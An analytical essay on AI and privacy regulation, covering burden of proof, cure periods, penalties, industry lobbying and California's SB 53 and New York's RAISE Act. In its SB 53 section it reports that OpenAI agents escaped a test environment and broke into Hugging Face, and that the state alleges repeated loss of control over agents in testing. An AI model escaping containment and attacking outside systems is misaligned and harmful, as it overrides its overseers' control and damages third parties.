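Frazier argues in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that rules written too early can raise costs and outlast their purpose. US rules require truck drivers to put warning triangles on the road when they stop. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, and regulators have not approved an update that would allow warning lights instead.

Frazier also reports that complying with the EU's data protection law cost Fortune 500 companies about $16 million and medium-sized businesses about $3 million. That would be 0.08 per cent of annual revenue for a Fortune 500 company with $20 billion in sales, and 3 per cent for a medium-sized business with $100 million. An early rule can therefore strengthen the largest companies, contrary to what many of its supporters want.

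The claim that rules are hard to undo is weaker. Frazier cites a study of hundreds of federal reviews, which found that agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 per cent of the time. Colorado repealed its AI law before it took effect. Statutes can be harder to change than agency rules, but so far AI companies have more often succeeded in weakening state laws than had to live with outdated ones.

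Frazier proposes "sunrise clauses", under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown it can enforce it. This would prevent some arbitrary enforcement, but it would also give opponents a new way to stop a law, by keeping the regulator's budget too small for it ever to qualify. The EU's original plan to tie its AI duties to unfinished technical standards had a similar weakness.

Whether to wait for more proof before regulating depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Companies can recover the cost of unnecessary paperwork if a rule comes too early, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe if it comes too late. Waiting is more defensible if better information will emerge without a rule, as it might when independent researchers can study a product freely. They often cannot freely study the most advanced AI models because developers control access.

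### Who has to prove what under current AI laws

A law's burden of proof matters most when nobody has good evidence, because it determines what happens in the meantime.

| Law | What someone must show | Who must show it | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, 1976 | The chemical poses an unreasonable risk | EPA | Sales continue |
| EU chemicals law (REACH) | Basic safety data on the chemical | Company | The company cannot sell it |
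| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The system meets the Act's requirements | Provider | The provider cannot legally sell it |
| EU AI Act, models above 10^25 operations | The model poses no systemic risk | Developer | Extra duties apply |
| California SB 53 | The developer broke a reporting duty or its own safety framework | Attorney general | The model stays available |
| Texas AI law | The company intended to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general | The system stays in use |

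The EU puts more of the burden on companies, although most providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves. California's law requires reports that give the state evidence it would otherwise lack, but it lets developers write their own safety plans and does not require them to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

Texas law requires the most proof from the regulator. A system's unequal effect on different groups is not enough by itself to prove intent, so the attorney general would usually need internal records showing what the company wanted.

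New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The 1976 chemicals law used the same phrase, and New York would have had similar trouble proving the risk. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, which has no such ban.

Putting the burden of proof on the regulator is often fair. A developer cannot prove that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so a law that demanded such proof would amount to a ban. But the developer can show that it ran specified tests and reported the results. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's federal testing programme would come closer to requiring this than any state law on frontier models.

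### Studies that do not hold up a rule

A legislature can make a study less likely to stall by giving the commission a deadline and the power to demand information, which New York City's task force lacked. It can also pass the cheaper process rules immediately and study only the substantive ones. In 2024, for example, California could have required incident reports while its experts considered the rest.

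In 1984, Congress banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste after a series of dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. Lawyers call this a "hammer" provision. Companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay needed the agency to finish, and the EPA issued the last large group of standards in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. An AI law could work the same way by requiring outside testing of the largest models from a fixed date unless the legislature adopts a different rule after reading a commission's report.

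## Weak enforcement: no lawsuits, cure periods and low penalties

A law can cover the right companies, start on time and require reasonable proof, and still change little because nobody is likely to enforce it. Suppose that ignoring a duty saves a company $5 million, the chance of a penalty is one in ten and the penalty is $1 million. Breaking the law then costs the company $100,000 on average. Many companies would obey anyway to protect their reputations, but the law gives the rest little reason to. Opponents can weaken a law this way without changing any of its duties.

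| Part of the law | Weak version | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Only the attorney general | A busy office brings few cases |
| Cure period | Every violator may fix the breach first | Breaking the law is free until the state notices |
| Penalty | A fixed maximum | The cost shrinks as the company grows |
| Rule-making | No agency can add detail | Closing a gap takes a new bill |
| Staff and budget | No new money | Nobody checks the reports |

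Each of these choices has a reasonable defence. An attorney general can choose cases that matter to the public, while private lawyers tend to choose profitable ones. A cure period spares a small business that misread a new law, and a cap stops a court from bankrupting a company for filing a form late. But the weaknesses add up when one law combines several of them, as in Colorado's 2026 AI law, which has a sole enforcer, a cure period and funding for less than half a full-time position.

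A fixed cap is also a much smaller burden for larger companies. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, while one with $20 billion does so in 26 minutes.

### Privacy bills in Washington and Virginia

Nearly twenty states have passed general privacy laws since California did in 2018, and the most contested part has been how the laws are enforced. Washington State's legislature considered such a bill in 2019. Microsoft led the lobbying for it, according to *Laboratories of Capture*, a report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One. One of the company's policy directors crossed out parts of the draft he disliked. The state attorney general's office testified in favor of letting individuals sue (a private right of action), but legislators left this out.

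The Washington bill failed that year and in each of the next three. In 2020 the two chambers could not agree on enforcement. In 2021 the Senate passed a new version 48–1, and a House committee then proposed letting people sue, according to The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021), but the chambers again did not agree. Microsoft and Amazon had testified for the bill. Local privacy groups, which wanted strong enforcement, thought it too weak and helped to stop it.

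Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2021, about six weeks after its introduction. Its chief sponsor, Dave Marsden, said that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft (Feathers and Ng, 2022, *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company that doesn't fix a violation within the 30-day cure period faces a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation.

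Marsden defended the arrangement, telling Feathers and Ng that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything" and that privacy groups had been unprepared. The groups replied that they could not fight in so many states at once. Marsden relied on the Future of Privacy Forum for neutral answers to technical questions. It is a think tank whose listed funders are mostly technology companies, and it says that donors do not set its agenda.

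### How the Virginia model spread

Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* used confidential company documents to report that Amazon had killed or undermined privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. Amazon's political donations in Virginia had risen tenfold over five years. According to Business Insider's *Former Biden aide helped Amazon kill off dozens of privacy laws nationwide*, Amazon called the story's premise "flawed" and said it relied on early, incomplete drafts.

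Marsden's account independently supports Reuters' reporting on the Virginia draft. The count of bills is less certain because it comes from Amazon employees' descriptions of their own victories, and lobbyists have a reason to impress their employers.

The Markup found in April 2021 that 14 of 20 states with proposed privacy laws had bills that followed Virginia's model or were weaker. But sponsors in Illinois and Kentucky said they had not consulted industry and had looked to other states' bills. Shared text is therefore weak evidence of lobbying in any one state, because legislators with few staff could copy Virginia's law once it had passed.

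A year later, Feathers and Ng reviewed all 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two industry groups while those bills were pending. The true number may be higher because some states had no current data, but the count also includes people who may have been lobbying on other subjects. By July 2025, EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) listed 17 states with what the privacy group calls industry-drafted laws.

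Bills that let people sue had a hard time:

- **Connecticut:** The Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, proposed a right to sue in 2020. His bill failed, as did a revised version in 2021. The 2022 law left the right out, and Consumer Reports backed it only to prevent something weaker, according to Zeng and colleagues.
- **Oklahoma:** A sponsor told The Markup that AT&T's lobbyists had persuaded House leaders to delay his bill. He later accepted a version closer to Virginia's, and it died without a hearing.
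- **Florida:** A Senate committee removed the right to sue from its bill in 2021, while the House kept it. The session ended without an agreement.
- **North Dakota:** The House voted its bill down 75–19.

The defeat in North Dakota happened in the open, and companies stated their objections publicly elsewhere. An advertising lobbyist told The Markup that private lawsuits would be a "bonanza for the trial bar". More quietly, companies offered legislators a finished bill without a private right to sue, which let legislators vote for privacy and avoid the argument over lawsuits.

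### What cure periods do

California's first privacy law guaranteed companies 30 days to fix a violation. In July 2021 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that three-quarters of the companies his office had notified had complied within that time. This was quick and cheap for everyone, and is the best evidence in favour of cure periods. Sephora later had to settle because it did not fix the problem after receiving a notice that June. The guarantee ended in 2023.

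Cure periods let companies wait for a notice before they comply. If a state checks 20 of the 2,000 covered companies each year, a company has a 1 per cent chance of being checked in any given year. A company that receives a notice then only has to do what the law already required, and it keeps whatever it earned from the breach.

A company may also use the cure period to stall. Connecticut told the ticket seller TicketNetwork in November 2023 that its privacy notice broke the law. According to the state, the company repeatedly said it had fixed the problems when it had not. TicketNetwork paid $85,000 in July 2025, about 20 months after the warning.

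Some breaches cannot be undone. A company can rewrite a privacy notice, but it can't reverse an attack that its AI system has already carried out. California's SB 53 has no cure period. Texas gives companies 60 days to fix breaches of its AI law, and that provision has no expiry date.

### Illinois, where people can sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation, or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself.

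Facebook later settled for $650 million over its photo-tagging feature, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, the year a judge approved its settlement, although it also faced pressure elsewhere.

Most cases, however, involved employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. Four scans a day for 250 days, at $1,000 each, come to $1 million per worker per year. The defendant, the burger chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The judges suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

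In August 2024, the legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. That person could now win $1,000, or $5,000 for a reckless breach.

There is a strong argument that the Illinois law's old damages rule deterred too much. A penalty over a time clock should not run to billions of dollars, and some companies withheld products from the state. Sony, for instance, does not sell its robot dog there. The case against letting people sue is weaker, because Illinois removed the worst of the problem and kept that right.

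Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law. The state brought its first case in 2022, against Meta, more than a decade after the law took effect, and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. That is about $46 per Texan, close to the $51 per Illinois resident that Facebook paid to settle a private lawsuit there. A determined attorney general can win about as much per resident as private lawyers, but Texans had to wait for one who wanted to bring a case. The Texas money also went to the state, while Illinois users who filed claims received several hundred dollars each.

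### Three AI bills and five sets of enforcement terms

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July 2024 Anthropic asked him to drop the bill's new state agency and its penalties for breaches that had not yet caused harm. Amendments made much of this change that August, when the bill left the suspense file. Wiener called the changes he accepted reasonable. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI still opposed it.

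Both chambers passed SB 1047. Mission Local reported that eight California members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it and called its concerns "hypothetical". Newsom publicly vetoed it that September and gave his reasons. His office later helped shape the final amendments to SB 53, Wiener's narrower replacement, the co-sponsor Encode told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

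New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it, because Governor Kathy Hochul made amendments a condition of her signature, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Version | Maximum penalty | Penalty before any harm | Outside audit | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before August 2024 | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | Yes | Yearly | New Frontier Model Division |
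| SB 1047, as passed | Same | Only for an imminent threat to public safety, though a court could order a company to stop | Yearly | Existing agency, with a new board |
| SB 53, 2025 | $1 million per violation | Yes | None | Office of Emergency Services takes reports |
| RAISE Act, as passed | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes | None | Attorney general and homeland security officials take reports |
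| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | None | New office in the financial regulator |

In every version, only state officials could bring the main claims.

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum first penalty would have been at least $10 million, and higher for costlier models. SB 53 caps each penalty at $1 million, whatever the model cost. Its penalty clause applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models have to report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

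SB 53 is stronger than the bill Newsom vetoed in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty before anyone gets hurt. But its duties are weaker. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, so a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

Audit requirements were the clearest loss. In September 2025, the sponsor of SB 53 removed a requirement for audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says the bill changed "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. According to MultiState, the RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before the legislature passed it.

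New York's amendments cut penalties by 90 per cent, but they also created an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. MultiState reports that large developers must pay for the office and that it may consider extra reporting requirements. The California law has neither feature. A regulator with its own income and the power to close gaps could matter more than a high maximum penalty that no court imposes.

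Anthropic backed SB 53, and business groups including the Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to CalMatters. Wiener did not present the law as a defeat. His office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill drew on the "trust, but verify" approach of experts Newsom had convened after the veto. Wiener also had little choice, since Newsom would again decide whether to sign.

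Tech:NYC, an industry group, argued in *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure* that phrases in SB 1047 such as "unreasonable risk" left too much to interpretation. The objection is reasonable, because vague duties are harder to justify when the penalties are large.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53's main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. The two sides disagreed about whether the company had followed its own safety framework, which they interpreted differently. No public enforcement action under SB 53 had appeared by early December 2026. The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it cannot be enforced yet.

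SB 53 faced a bigger test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

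California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the public records law, so outsiders cannot easily see them. The state will publish its first summary of them in 2027, and Johnson (2025) reports that the summary will not identify the models involved.

Only whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue under SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Employees could expose a breach, but the law's whistleblower protection covers only those whose job includes handling the risk of serious incidents. Winshell, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), traces that limit to late amendments. An engineer without that responsibility who finds a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

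Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophic harm, though OpenAI could have disputed that the attack met that standard of risk.

The yearly audits might have mattered more. Mission Local reports that outside researchers investigated the attack only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed to look at 18 days of activity and not to judge the company's safeguards. An auditor with a legal mandate would not have needed to accept those terms.

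California turned to older laws to sue OpenAI. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

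The unfair competition law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations and order a company to change what it does. The law also lets private parties sue, and four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it four days before the state's case, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the non-profits want to halt further development.

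Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under that law, and they must show that the conduct cost them money or property, which will be difficult for advocacy groups. Still, the two most ambitious cases against AI developers that autumn relied on a general law that predates the AI bills.

### Does a weak first law lead to a stronger one?

Some laws have grown stronger. California voters added an enforcement agency to the state's privacy law in 2020, two years after it passed. Connecticut adopted the Virginia model in 2022, then let its guaranteed cure period expire and narrowed its exemption for banks. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Several states have also adopted bills like SB 53, although *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*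 (Lansing, 2026) describes SB 53 as far weaker than its original draft.

Weak laws can also be used to block stronger ones. Feathers and Ng found that an industry coalition asked Hawaii's legislators to kill a privacy bill because it departed from the Virginia model. The ACLU of Northern California's *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground* argues that companies first pass weak state laws, then complain of a "patchwork" to get the strong ones replaced. Virginia has since added protections for children's and reproductive health data, but its privacy law still has the same sole enforcer and permanent cure period.

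Washington refused to pass a weak general privacy law, and its general bill last failed in 2022. The next year, the state passed a strict health data law that residents can enforce in court. But Washingtonians went without the general privacy rights that Virginians had, even if those rights were weakly enforced. Nobody can say what either state would have done if it had chosen differently.

The details of the first law probably matter more than its overall strength. A weak law does the most lasting damage if it also stops cities or states from going further, as the tobacco laws did. It is more useful if it gives officials information they can use to argue for amendments. SB 53 has done this only partly, because its definition of an incident kept the Hugging Face attack out of the state's reports. New York's office can ask for more information without a new bill, so the RAISE Act looks like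 the better foundation, even though it is narrower than the version legislators first passed.

Legislators also have options between allowing no private lawsuits and adopting the old Illinois rule. They can allow one recovery per person, or let people sue to stop a practice but not for damages. They can let city and county prosecutors sue, as California does under its unfair competition law, so that enforcement does not depend on one elected official. They can also limit cure periods to first breaches where a fix would repair the harm.
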